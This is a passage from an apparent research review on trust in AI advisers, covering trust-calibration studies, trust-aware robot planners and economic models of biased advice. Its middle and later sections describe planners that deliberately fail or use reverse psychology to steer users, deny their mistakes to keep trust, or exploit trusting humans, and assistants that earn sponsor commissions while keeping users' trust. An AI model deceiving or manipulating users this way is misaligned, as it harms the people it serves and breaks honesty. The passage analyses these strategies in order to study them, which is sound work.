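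*Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023) distinguishes trust questionnaires that concentrate on performance from those that concentrate on the relationship, and notes a recent trend towards mixing the two. The two factors in the Trust of Automated Systems Test, a performance questionnaire, are how well users think they understand the system and how well they think it performs. A user could give a system the highest score on both while believing that it served an advertiser's interests. Moritz Körber's 2018 questionnaire, by contrast, includes a short section on the developers' intentions, with an item on whether they take the user's well-being seriously.

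Wischnewski and colleagues found that many of the scales researchers use distinguish trust in performance, process and purpose, but that few studies analysed the three separately. They name two that did, one on the effects of emotions such as hostility and the other on ways of repairing trust after a robot's mistake. In both, the three kinds of trust responded differently, so averaging them could have hidden the result.

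### Higher trust as a goal

Some researchers treat more trust as better. Wischnewski and colleagues found only two calibration studies in medicine. They rejected various other health papers, many of which tried to increase users' trust regardless of what the system could do. They suggest that researchers may do this because people tend to trust automation too little in healthcare. Researchers studying automated driving, where overtrust can kill someone, have tried far more often to reduce unwarranted trust.

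Similarly, Ventura and colleagues observe that much of the work on explanations tests whether an explanation increases trust, perceived usefulness or satisfaction. Even Lee and See, whose first recommendation is to design for appropriate trust, elsewhere advise designers on choosing a speaking rate and intonation "to maximize trust".

But this part of the charge applies mainly to researchers in neighbouring fields. People who study calibration have objected to this for two decades. Wischnewski and colleagues excluded any study that didn't compare trust with the system's actual abilities, and they warn that a good reputation or a humanlike appearance could make an unreliable system seem reliable. Their warning is about reliability, however. A designer could follow it by making sure that nobody overestimated how often the assistant was right about opening hours, and still not tell users about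 the commissions.

### Counting alignment as part of trustworthiness

A defender of calibration could accept most of these criticisms of the experiments and reply that they require only a broader definition of trustworthiness, one that includes alignment as well as competence. Calibration would then mean matching trust to both. Separating trust in competence from trust in alignment, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* also does, would allow for a user who is well calibrated about an assistant's skill but badly calibrated about its developer's intentions.

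This works as a definition. In the earlier formula, how often advice is right for the user depends on the share of decisions in which the objectives conflict, as well as on the adviser's skill. But a user can calibrate her trust only to something she can observe or reasonably infer, and the traveller can't tell from a bad stay that a sponsor was behind it.

Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Humans, AI, and Context*, interviewed 20 active users of Merlin, a free app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology that identifies birds from photos and recordings. They organised the answers by the three components of trustworthiness in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model. The users judged the app's ability mostly by their own experience, and most said it was right nine or ten times out of ten. They inferred its integrity from the reputation of the Cornell lab, although they didn't know how the app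 worked. They inferred its benevolence from the reputation of the birding community, to which they and the developers belong.

One user of the Merlin app reasoned that few birders would try to corrupt the system "because it doesn't benefit anybody". Another contrasted the app with advertisements, which they thought had "malicious intent". A third found voice assistants creepy because they might be monitoring people, but was happy with Merlin.

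These are sensible inferences. The lab studies and conserves birds, so it has good reason to want correct identifications, and some users pointed out that mistaken sightings can harm that work. But the users all inferred the app's benevolence from the people around it, without observing it directly. If a company bought Merlin and began using it to sell binoculars, the app would probably keep its good reputation for a while, and the users' method of judging its motives would fail to detect the change.

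The users were much better at checking competence. They compared the app's answer with reference photos, looked for the bird they had heard, considered whether the species was common in the area or asked more experienced birders. Some refused to accept an identification they couldn't verify. Novices had a harder time, and one said the app had been perfect "as far as I know" but said they wouldn't recognise a mistake. All these checks work because the bird's species doesn't depend on anyone's interests.

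The study is limited as evidence about trust in general because its twenty participants were all regular users who presumably liked the app, and the stakes were low. But it shows that people can form a view about an AI system's motives without being able to test it, and that they may have good reasons for that view. So the broader definition answers the charge in principle, but it leaves users dependent on information from outside the interaction, such as who owns the product and how the owner makes money.

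### Without a known answer or a stable goal

A more radical objection is that calibration is often the wrong aim. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) imagines a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in heavy fog, with a thunderstorm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true, and the hiker takes it. But the left path has no trees for shelter. The storm gets worse, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. We learn very little about whether the decision was good from knowing that the advice was accurate and the hiker trusted it.

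They argue that calibration makes three assumptions. Someone must be able to tell whether the machine's output is correct. The standard for judging the machine must stay the same, even though talking to an AI system may change what the user believes or wants. And the options, goals and possible consequences must all be fixed in advance. Following earlier decision theorists, they call problems that meet such conditions small-world problems. Large-world problems are open-ended, with goals or consequences that nobody fully knows. They say that calibration suits small-world problems and that researchers have carelessly extended it to large-world ones.

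The best test of this argument is a theory with precisely stated assumptions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from her own. The appropriate level of reliance is that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations and always chooses the one with the higher expected payoff. This corrects the usual scoring of experiments, which counts accepting any wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the advice had the higher expected payoff at the time.

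Guo and colleagues then separate two ways of falling short of the ideal. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. They express each loss as a share of the most an ideal decision-maker could gain by choosing case by case between the AI and her own judgment, instead of always following whichever is better overall.

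They applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission test questions with an AI system's help. Bansal's team suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because people relied on the AI too much. People did follow its advice too often, but this hurt their results very little. Most of their loss came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions.

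The framework can handle differing objectives quite easily, because the payoff can be whatever serves the user. In the earlier example, the adviser is 90% accurate by its own standard and the user is right 70% of the time alone. If she could recognise every conflict between their objectives, she would be right 84% of the time. Assuming their mistakes are independent, she would then follow the adviser in about 55% of their disagreements.

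Now suppose that she follows the adviser in 55% of their disagreements, chosen at random. Her level of reliance is perfect, so her reliance loss is zero. Yet she is right only 68% of the time, which is worse than if she had ignored the adviser. Her discrimination loss is about 116% of the most she could have gained from the adviser.

This mathematics does not assume a shared goal, and it shows why getting the overall amount of trust right offers so little protection. But somebody has to specify the user's payoff, and Benk and Sokol reply that this is the difficulty. They say the framework works only when the decision problem "is already settled".

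Their objection about the known answer seems too strong. Researchers can often tell that one option is worse than another without knowing which option is best. If an assistant sends a traveller to a partner site that charges £20 more for the same room on the same terms, she is worse off whatever she wants from her holiday. Likewise, if two loans differ only in their interest rates, a borrower is worse off with the higher rate. Researchers could use cases like these to test whether people notice biased advice, without having to decide what is best for each person.

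The objection about changing goals is much harder to answer. Suppose the traveller first asks for somewhere cheap and quiet, but after half an hour with the assistant she wants a spa, which a sponsor's hotel has. If researchers judge the advice by her original goal, they will penalise an assistant that taught her something useful, such as that the cheap, quiet hotel is next to a building site. If they judge it by her final goal, an assistant can score well by persuading her to want whatever it is selling. Guo and colleagues have no way to choose between these standards, and experiments usually avoid the question by giving participants a fixed task.

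A fixed set of options is also a problem. Guo and colleagues assume that the user has a recommendation of her own before she sees the AI's, so that the two can disagree. Someone who asks an assistant for five hotels in Lisbon may have no view of her own, and may never hear of the hotel she would have liked best, so she can lose out even if she chooses perfectly from the list. Guo and colleagues' measure of reliance doesn't apply to her, because she and the assistant never disagree.

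Benk and Sokol want researchers to focus less on whether people accept a recommendation and more on how people and AI systems could work out the problem together. The AI might help a person choose a strategy, or decide what her goals and alternatives are. This would be useful to the hiker, whose tool gave honest answers to too narrow a question. But it relies on a shared goal even more than calibration does. If a restaurant on the mountain paid the app's maker, an app that helped the hiker decide what the walk was for would have much more influence over where the hiker had lunch than one that could only give left or right directions.

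## Machines that plan around the user's trust

In the studies described so far, users adjusted their own trust. Some roboticists have the machine do part of this through trust-aware planning. The robot estimates how much a person trusts it, predicts how each possible action would change that trust, and chooses its actions partly for that effect. The motive is usually benign, since a robot that can carry a wine glass safely is of little use if people keep taking the glass away. But designers can use the same method to change trust for any purpose they choose.

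### How the planning works

A robot can't observe a person's trust, so the planner treats it as a hidden state, a number it infers from what the person does. If she stops the robot from picking up a glass, the planner lowers its estimate. The usual framework is a partially observable Markov decision process, a way to plan a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden.

The planner also needs a rule for how trust changes. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, represent trust as a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two running totals. One total, α, grows with good experiences, and the other, β, grows with bad ones:

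expected trust = α/(α + β)

after a success, α rises by 10; after a failure, β rises by 20

Suppose α is 100 and β is 50, so that expected trust is 0.67. A success raises it to 0.69, while a failure lowers it to 0.59, and the robot then needs four successes to bring it back to 0.67. Each outcome also changes trust less as the user gains experience with the robot. If α and β were both ten times as large, the same failure would lower trust by less than one percentage point. A machine with a long good record can therefore occasionally give bad advice, by mistake or on purpose, without losing much trust.

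Next comes the link from trust to behaviour. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, model a person who watches a robot reach for an object and decides whether to take over. Her trust determines b, her estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed. The probability that she lets it continue is

P = S(b × payoff if it succeeds + (1 − b) × payoff if it fails)

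where S(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and taking over is worth zero. For a wine glass, success is worth 3 points and failure costs 9. If she thinks the robot has a 90% chance of success, she lets it continue 86% of the time. At 60%, she does so only 14% of the time.

Finally, the planner needs a reward. The planner values each action by adding its immediate reward to the expected value of the situation that follows, including the new level of trust. An action with a small immediate reward can be the best choice if it makes the person more cooperative later. The other three parts of the model stay the same regardless of whose reward the planner uses.

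### A robot that drops bottles on purpose

Chen and colleagues' robot arm helped a person clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Moving a bottle earned 1 point, the can 2 and the glass 3. Dropping a sealed bottle carried no penalty, but dropping the can lost 4 points and breaking the glass lost 9. The researchers fitted their model to the choices and trust ratings of 222 people who watched videos of the robot. A model that included trust predicted people's choices only slightly better than one that left it out.

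They then compared a trust-aware planner with one that ignored trust, with 201 people online and 20 in a laboratory with a real robot. The robot never failed. The planner that ignored trust began with the glass, which was worth the most, and people often intervened. The trust-aware planner began with the bottles and left the glass until last. People stopped it from taking the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often in the laboratory, and teams using it scored more points. Average trust over the task did not differ significantly between the two planners. The trust-aware planner seems to have done better mainly because it attempted the glass at a better time.

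Next, Chen and colleagues calculated what the planner would do if the robot dropped the glass 90% of the time and could also fail on purpose. The robot first reached for the can, to test how much the person trusted it. If she let it continue, it deliberately failed with the bottles so that she would worry enough to take over when it reached for the glass. With a planner that maximised trust, the robot instead reached for the glass first, when she was most likely to intervene and so least likely to see a failure. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the planner that maximised the team's reward averaged −1.36 points and the one that maximised trust averaged −1.65.

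Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that fails on purpose, misleading the user about its ability, to protect a glass that both robot and user have reason to protect. They assume that people "will not expect the robot to deceive them on purpose", because human and robot share the same measure of success. The simulation shows that more trust can lead to worse results, but no real person worked with this robot.

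Suppose instead that the robot's owner earned a fee for every object the robot lifted, broken or not. The planner would then have reason to win the user's trust with the bottles before reaching for the glass. At first, the robot would behave just like the helpful one in the experiment.

### Manipulation and the proposed cure

Guo, Shi and Yang simulated a robot and a person searching 15 sites for threats. At each site, the robot recommends whether to wear protective gear, which prevents injury but is slow to use. The simulation compares two assumptions about how people with low trust behave. In the disuse model, they ignore the robot and use their own judgment, while in the reverse-psychology model they do the opposite of what it recommends.

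Under the reverse psychology model, the planner learns to manipulate the person. If her trust is 0.2, she will do the opposite of the robot's advice 80% of the time, so the robot can usually get her into protective gear by recommending against it. The advice then looks wrong, so her trust falls further and she becomes even easier to steer. The robot has the least control when her trust is 0.5, because she is equally likely to follow the advice or do the opposite. A failure changes trust more than a success does, so the planner tends to push trust down from 0.5.

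The manipulation works quite well for the team. With an accurate robot, teams that began with a trust of 0.33 lost 768 points on average, while those that began at 0.67 lost 798. But Guo, Shi and Yang worry that such a robot would eventually drive people to stop using it. They propose adding a bonus to the task reward at site k whenever the robot's action gains trust:

reward with bonus = task reward + 80/(1 + e^(0.5k)) if trust rises

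The bonus is worth about 30 points at the first site and almost nothing at the last. It makes the robot give honest advice in most situations while several sites remain, but the robot returns to manipulation at the end. The bonus adds almost nothing to the losses of teams that start with high trust. For teams that start with low trust, it raises the average loss from 768 to 833 points and final trust from 0.22 to 0.35.

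People who reliably do the opposite of what they are told are presumably rare, and the study did not test any. Under the more ordinary disuse model, the planner does not manipulate, because it treats its own estimate of the threat as better than the person's. When the researchers assumed instead that the person's estimate was better, the planner did better with low trust. So a user's trust helps a planner when its advice would earn more reward than her own choice would, which could be nearly all the time if the reward is a commission.

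### The same bonus with a different reward

The trust bonus would be less reassuring in an adviser whose reward differed from the user's. For example, a traveller might use a holiday assistant for 15 trips. On each trip, the assistant can recommend the best hotel for her or a worse one that earns it a 10-point commission. She follows its recommendation with a probability equal to her trust, which starts at 0.67, and she always finds out afterwards whether the advice was good. Her trust then changes by the rule above.

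Without a bonus, the assistant's most profitable plan is to recommend the best hotel once and the sponsor's hotel 14 times, which yields about 5.8 sponsored bookings on average. With the bonus, its best plan is to be honest for six trips, which raises the user's trust to 0.76, and then recommend the sponsor's hotel for the remaining nine. This yields about 5.1 sponsored bookings on average.

The bonus helps her a little, because it leads to several honest recommendations. But it also makes her follow more of the later bad ones, 57% compared with 41% without the bonus. If the sponsored trips at the end were also the expensive ones, she could easily be worse off. A provider with a single large sale to make on the last trip would behave well until then even without a bonus, because fourteen honest recommendations would raise her trust to 0.83.

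The example also assumes that she can recognise bad advice. If the sponsor's hotel seems nice and she never learns about the better one, her trust rises after a bad recommendation, and the assistant collects both the commission and the bonus.

Real machines can also raise or protect trust without improving their advice. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) fitted a hidden-trust model to 16 people working with simulated hospital delivery robots that failed a quarter of the time. After a failure, the robot gave a short or long explanation, apologised and promised to do better, or denied that it had made a mistake. People with high trust kept it with probability 0.88 after a denial, 0.83 after a short explanation, 0.74 after a long one and 0.67 after an apology. Once trust was low, a long explanation restored it with probability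 0.10, and the other responses were even less likely to restore it.

With so few people, the ranking could easily change in a larger study. But a planner that used these estimates to maximise trust would deny its mistakes to users who trusted it and explain them at length to users who didn't. Mangalindan and colleagues advise designers against false denials. The planner would avoid them only if its designers rewarded truthfulness or made it a rule.

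### When the user doesn't know the robot's objective

Most trust-aware planning gives the human and the robot the same reward. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) gives them different rewards and assumes that the human doesn't know the robot's. In its simplest example, the two take turns setting a table. Both gain a point for every plate on the table, but each loses points for the plates it carries. The robot can carry two plates at a time, but if it brings only one, the human may conclude that carrying plates is hard for it and fetch the rest herself.

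A rational human knows that the robot may be trying to influence her, while a trusting one takes its actions at face value. If both have good reason to think that carrying plates is easy for the robot, the rational human isn't fooled if it carries only one. The robot therefore carries all four, giving her 4 points and itself 2.4. With the trusting human, it carries one plate and she carries two, so she gets 2 points and the robot gets 2.8. The robot can mislead the rational human too if she begins with only a vague idea of how hard carrying plates is for it.

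Misleading a user can sometimes help her in these models. When Losey and Sadigh simulated a human and a robot pushing a table, the robot first pulled it the wrong way to persuade the human to take over, and both scored better than under the alternatives. In a small experiment, they had ten people balance a virtual pendulum with a robot that sometimes unbalanced it to get them more involved. The participants did more of the work, but they kept the pendulum upright for less of the time and wrongly concluded that the robot wasn't trying to keep it upright. Losey and Sadigh suggest that such robots could help in rehabilitation, where patients benefit from doing more for themselves.

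### A robot that learns the user's values but keeps its own

In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested different objectives on 54 students in two experiments. Each participant guided a simulated soldier through 40 sites per mission. A drone reported the chance of a threat at each site, and an AI adviser recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending the robot took about 15 seconds, while meeting a threat without it reduced health by 5 points.

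The adviser and the participant could weigh these costs differently:

reward = −(health weight × health lost) − (time weight × time lost)

The two weights add up to 1. Trust rises if the recommended action turns out at least as well as the alternative, judged by the participant's own weights, and falls otherwise. An adviser could therefore always recommend the best action by its own standard and still lose the participant's trust.

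In the model, a user with trust t takes the recommended action with probability t + (1 − t)q, where q is the probability that she would have chosen it anyway. The adviser uses this formula to infer her weights from her choices by inverse reinforcement learning. When t is 0.9, she accepts at least 90% of recommendations whatever her values are, so her acceptance is weak evidence about what she wants. Refusals are much more informative, but a user who trusts the adviser a great deal rarely refuses, so it has few chances to learn that it is serving her badly.

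The experiments compared three strategies. The non-learner assumed that the participant's weights matched its own. The adaptive learner estimated her weights and adopted them. The non-adaptive learner also estimated her weights, but used them only to predict her trust and behaviour while it pursued its own objective. A commercial adviser that studied its users to sell to them would work much like the non-adaptive learner.

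In the first experiment, with 30 people, the adviser started with typical weights for health and time, estimated from earlier participants from the same university. In the second, with 24 people, it started with no information about their values, so its fixed weights treated health and time equally, though most people cared more about health.

| Average result | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
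|---|---|---|---|
| Good starting estimate: trust (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Good starting estimate: recommendations followed, of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Good starting estimate: performance score | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| No starting estimate: trust (0–1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| No starting estimate: recommendations followed, of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| No starting estimate: performance score | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

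When the adviser started with a good estimate, the strategies performed about equally, presumably because its fixed weights were already close to the participants' own. The only significant difference was that people were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner. Without a good estimate, people trusted the adaptive learner far more and followed more of its advice. Performance didn't differ significantly in either experiment.

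In the second experiment, the non-adaptive learner, which learned the users' values but ignored them, had a trust score only 0.03 higher than the non-learner's. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that people can notice when an adviser doesn't share their priorities, even if it has a model of them.

But conditions were about as favourable to the user as possible. Participants saw the drone's estimate before each choice and the outcome after it, and they knew how much they cared about health. According to the same team's *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), this information was usually enough for them to decide well without the adviser, which would explain why performance barely changed.

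The adviser also had few ways to exploit what it learned. It could only recommend one of two actions, and it had no sponsor or sales target. Its objective was a different balance between the soldier's health and the mission's speed. An adviser that also chose its words, timing and list of options might exploit the same knowledge much more effectively.

Another paper by the same team, *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), explains why the adviser had no trust bonus. The team's model of behaviour removes the manipulation that Guo, Shi and Yang found, but only "as long as the values of the human and the robot are aligned", which may not be true of the non-adaptive learner.

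### Why risk changes the effect on trust

*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* also reports that alignment matters more for trust when risk is high. In simulations where the robot's weights differed from the human's, trust stayed high when 30% of sites contained threats but fell sharply when 70% did. The paper compares low and high risk only in simulation. Its human results have the same figures as the second experiment above, in which threats appeared at 23 of the 40 sites.

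The simulated result arises because the adviser and the user weigh health and time differently. An unprotected encounter with a threat loses 10 units of health, and sending the armoured robot takes 10 units of time. An adviser that weighs the two equally has almost no reason to recommend protection. For a user who gives health a weight of 0.7, skipping protection loses 7 points if there is a threat, and using it always loses 3. The adviser is therefore wrong for her at exactly the sites that have a threat. Raising the threat level from 30% to 70% raises the share of decisions in which their objectives conflict by the same amount.

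"High risk" here means that conflicts are frequent, while the harm from each conflict stays the same. The share of decisions that involve a conflict also determined whether the 90% accurate adviser in the earlier example was worth following. The financial assistant described earlier would count as low risk by this measure because it had few conflicts, even though one involved the user's mortgage. Her trust would probably stay high until the mortgage decision.

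Shared values don't guarantee trust. In one simulation, the human and the robot both cared almost entirely about health, but trust was still low. The robot planned for expected outcomes, but the human judged it by what actually happened, so its caution looked like a mistake when protection turned out to be unnecessary.

### Recent work on influence and trust

Some recent work has considered how much trust a machine needs before it can influence someone. Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, model a self-driving car that nudges forward at a junction to signal that it may go. Trust, θ, is the weight that a human driver gives to the signal:

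new belief = (1 − θ) × old belief + θ × belief if she fully trusted the signal

Suppose the driver thinks there is a 30% chance that the car will go, and would hold back only at 50%. Even a perfectly clear signal raises her belief only to 0.3 + 0.7θ, where θ is her trust, so it changes what she does only if θ is at least 0.29. Peng and colleagues prove that such a minimum exists for any signalling scheme in their model. They tested the idea only in simulation, with a car whose sole aim was to make the driver more careful. A car with another aim would face the same threshold, so raising her trust above it would help that car influence her too.

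Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, tested real people in a situation where the two sides' aims conflict. A self-driving car tries to merge in front of a human driver, who would rather not give way. Its planner combines two costs:

cost = β × influence cost + (1 − β) × trust cost

This β is a setting between 0 and 1, unrelated to the one in the trust rule. At 0, the car drives predictably and tends to yield, while at 1 it drives unpredictably so that the human driver becomes cautious and lets it in. An adaptive version drives to keep the human's trust, but switches to influencing her when too few of its recent merges have succeeded or when she seems to expect it to yield.

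In a simulator study by Mun and colleagues, thirty people drove 20 times against each of three versions of a car. They increasingly exploited the predictable version by refusing to let it in. Their median trust, out of 7, was 5 for the predictable car, 3 for the adaptive one and 2 for the one that always tried to influence them. The adaptive car got drivers to yield about as well as this last car did. The researchers regard the adaptive car as preserving trust, though a rating of 3 is below the midpoint of the scale. The drivers could see the car cutting in, and they were competing with it for space rather than taking its advice.

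Trust-aware design can also protect users. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) found that doctors accepted 26% of an AI assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, and 8% when it was lower. Their assistant gave reasons for its advice when users' trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. Across tasks for doctors and laypeople, this cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. A provider could use the same trust ratings to time its sales pitches.

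Srinivasan and Thomason couldn't reliably identify moments of high or low trust from users' behaviour alone, which makes trust harder to manage, whether for good or bad purposes. But a provider could ask users how much they trust its assistant, as the experimenters did after every question.

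## What a user can learn from an adviser with other goals

A robot that plans around a person's trust does best when she doesn't ask why it acts as it does. Economists who model advice usually assume instead that the user knows exactly what the adviser's goals are and interprets everything it tells her accordingly. Frechette (2017) sorts the main models by whether the user can verify the adviser's messages and whether the adviser can commit in advance to a rule for sending them. In cheap talk models, neither is possible. In Bayesian persuasion the adviser can commit, and in models of disclosure the user can verify.

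### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is communication that is free to send, not binding and impossible for the listener to check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a rational listener can learn from it when the adviser's interests differ somewhat from hers.

Suppose a user wants a laptop but doesn't know how much to spend. The right amount for her is equally likely to be any figure between £500 and £1,500. A shop's AI assistant can work it out by asking what she does all day, but the shop would like her to spend £50 more than that. The user and the shop each have a loss that grows with the square of the difference between what she spends and their own ideal amount. If the price range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the shop's bias, b, is 1/20.

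A shop's assistant can't credibly tell a customer exactly how much she should spend. If she believed exact figures, the assistant would serve the shop best by adding £50. She would foresee this and subtract £50, which would give the assistant a reason to add £100, and so on. She can trust only vaguer advice, such as "basic" or "mid-range", because moving her up a whole category would often make her spend more than even the shop wants.

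For a customer exactly on the line between two categories, the shop must be equally happy with either message. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT, derives the rule that follows from this:

next cut-off = 2 × this cut-off − previous cut-off + 4b

Each category is therefore wider than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.2 here. Three categories fit between 0 and 1, with cut-offs at 2/15 and 7/15. Four would not fit, because the extra widths alone would add up to 1.2.

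| Right amount for the user | Message | What she spends |
|---|---|---|
| £500 to £633 | Basic | £567 |
| £633 to £967 | Mid-range | £800 |
| £967 to £1,500 | High-end | £1,233 |

The top category is four times as wide as the bottom one. The shop gains if the user thinks she needs an expensive laptop, so she can learn more precisely what she needs when the assistant tells her that a cheap one will do.

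With the £50 bias, her typical error (the root mean square) is about £126, compared with £289 if she had no advice. The shop loses too, because her errors also hurt it and she spends the right amount on average, so it gets none of the extra £50. If b is 1/4 or more, which is £250 here, not even two categories fit, so she learns nothing and spends £1,000 whatever the assistant tells her.

The user in this model already knows the shop's motive to the pound. This transparency stops the assistant from misleading her, but it can't restore the information lost to the conflict of interest.

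She would do better to let the assistant buy the laptop. She would then overspend by £50 every time, which is less than the typical error of £126 when she chooses using its advice. Wolitzky notes that delegation makes more outcomes possible than cheap talk does, because the user gives up the chance to second-guess the advice. In this example, delegating beats choosing for herself whenever the bias is below about £289. But she would need to be sure the bias is that small, because once she delegates she cannot protect herself if it is larger than she thinks.

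What a user can learn from an adviser depends on the kind of bias as well as its size. Wolitzky describes an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller earns the same from either of two products. The seller can credibly tell the buyer which is better, which raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and benefits them both. A holiday assistant that earned the same commission on every hotel could credibly rank hotels, even if nobody should trust its advice on whether to take a holiday. Its rankings would lose that credibility if only one hotel paid it a commission.

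In laboratory experiments, people behave roughly as the theory predicts, but they are more honest. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, found that senders conveyed less information as their interests moved away from the receivers'. Average payoffs were very close to the predictions, but senders' messages consistently revealed more than they would have if everyone were purely strategic.

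### An honest rule that gives the user nothing

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) models an adviser who commits to a rule for what it will reveal. The paper's example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must report the results in full. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She still convicts 60% of defendants, because convicting them is the best decision she can make on the evidence.

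The same arithmetic works for a shopping assistant. Suppose 30% of products suit a user. A suitable purchase is worth £10 to her and an unsuitable one costs her £10, so without advice she should buy nothing. The provider earns the same from every sale. It publishes the assistant's rule, and the assistant always follows it:

- if a product suits her, recommend it;
- if it doesn't, recommend it with probability 3/7.

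Out of 100 products, the assistant recommends all 30 suitable ones and 3/7 of the 70 others, which is another 30. A recommended product therefore suits her exactly half the time. Buying it is just as good for her as not buying it, and the model assumes that she buys when she is indifferent. (In practice the assistant could recommend very slightly fewer bad products to tip the balance.)

| Assistant's rule | What the user believes | Products bought, of 100 | Suitable | User's net gain |
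|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend only suitable products | The truth | 30 | 30 | £300 |
| Recommend suitable products and 3/7 of the rest | The truth | 60 | 30 | £0 |
| Recommend everything | The truth | 0 | 0 | £0 |
| Recommend everything | That the assistant shares her goal | 100 | 30 | −£400 |

Under the published rule, the user's trust is perfectly calibrated for every message. She correctly expects a recommended product to suit her half the time and an omitted product never to suit her. She is right to follow every recommendation, yet she ends up no better off than if she had never opened the app, while the provider has made 60 sales.

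High accuracy wouldn't prove that the advice was useful either. If an unsuitable purchase cost her £90 instead of £10, she would buy only when a recommendation was at least 90% likely to be right. The provider's best rule would then be to recommend about 33 products, 30 of them suitable. The £300 she gained on those 30 would cancel out the £300 she lost on the other three or so.

The user might gain no more from a provider that cared somewhat about its customers. Suppose it earns £10 per sale and counts each pound that the user gains or loses as worth 90p of its own. An unsuitable sale in the original example is still worth £1 to it, so its best rule is the same and she still gains nothing. It has reason to stop only when it values her money at least as much as its own. In other examples, Kamenica and Gentzkow find that bringing the two sides' preferences closer together can even reduce communication,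 whereas in Crawford and Sobel's model it makes communication more informative.

She would benefit from a stricter standard of accuracy than her interests require at the moment of purchase. If she could bind herself to ignore any assistant whose recommendations were less than 80% accurate, the provider would recommend 37.5 products out of 100, of which 30 would suit her, and she would gain £225. But once she has a recommendation with a 50% chance of suiting her, she gains nothing by refusing it. A regulator or consumer group could set the standard for her.

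Advice that withholds information can also benefit the person who receives it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) describes an investor who cares only about short-term returns, choosing between two stocks with help from an adviser who cares only about long-term returns. The stocks with the highest short-term returns do badly later. If the adviser reveals everything or nothing, the investor picks a good long-term stock a third of the time. A partly informative recommendation raises this to five times in nine, and the investor still has reason to follow it.

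### Whether a provider can commit

Software seems well suited to commitment, since a provider can fix the code that ranks products before any customer arrives. But the theory also requires the user to know the rule. Dughmi and Xu stress that a signal means nothing in itself, and that the receiver interprets it by knowing how the sender chooses signals. Users of commercial assistants rarely know this, and the provider can change the rule overnight. Dughmi and Xu note that a common defence of assuming commitment is that an adviser in a long relationship has to protect its credibility, and so behaves as if it had committed.

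*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers commitment that only sometimes holds. In its example, a central bank's report sometimes follows an official procedure and is sometimes whatever the country's leader wants, and firms can't tell which kind they are reading. Suppose the shopping assistant likewise follows its published rule with probability c and otherwise recommends everything. The provider can make up for a lower c by publishing a stricter rule, which keeps recommendations 50% accurate overall. But if c is below 4/7, even a rule of recommending only suitable products leaves recommendations less than 50% accurate, and a rational user stops buying.

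So the provider has good reason to have an auditor confirm that the assistant follows its published rule. If c is only 0.5, an audit that raised it to 1 would increase sales from zero to 60, but the user's gain would be zero both before and after. An audit helps her only if it also examines whether the rule benefits her.

Language models can learn this kind of persuasion. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to move another model's opinion towards a chosen position. Training made even a small model significantly more persuasive, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of receiving model. People in the study only judged whether the receiving model's changes of opinion were reasonable, so we can't tell from the experiment how well the training would work on users.

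### A limit on what the user can gain

The shopping assistant judges one product at a time. A user may gain something from an adviser that knows many related facts, even if the adviser serves only its own objective. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, proved a limit on how much the user can gain.

In their model there are n yes-or-no facts, such as whether each of ten products suits the user. She scores a point for every fact she guesses correctly, while the AI scores a point whenever she guesses yes. The AI sees all the facts and commits to a rule that maximises its own expected score. She knows the rule and how likely each combination of facts is. If R₀ is her expected score without advice, then with advice she can expect at most

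(n + R₀)/2

The AI's advice can close at most half the gap between the user's own score and a perfect one. If she would get 7 out of 10 alone, she can expect at most 8.5 with the advice. She can always get at least half the facts right by herself, so advice can never raise her score by more than 50% of what she would get alone.

The proof starts from a limit on the combined score of the user and the AI. Both can score if the true answer is yes, but exactly one of them scores if it is no, depending on the user's guess. Any score the AI can guarantee itself therefore puts an upper limit on the user's score.

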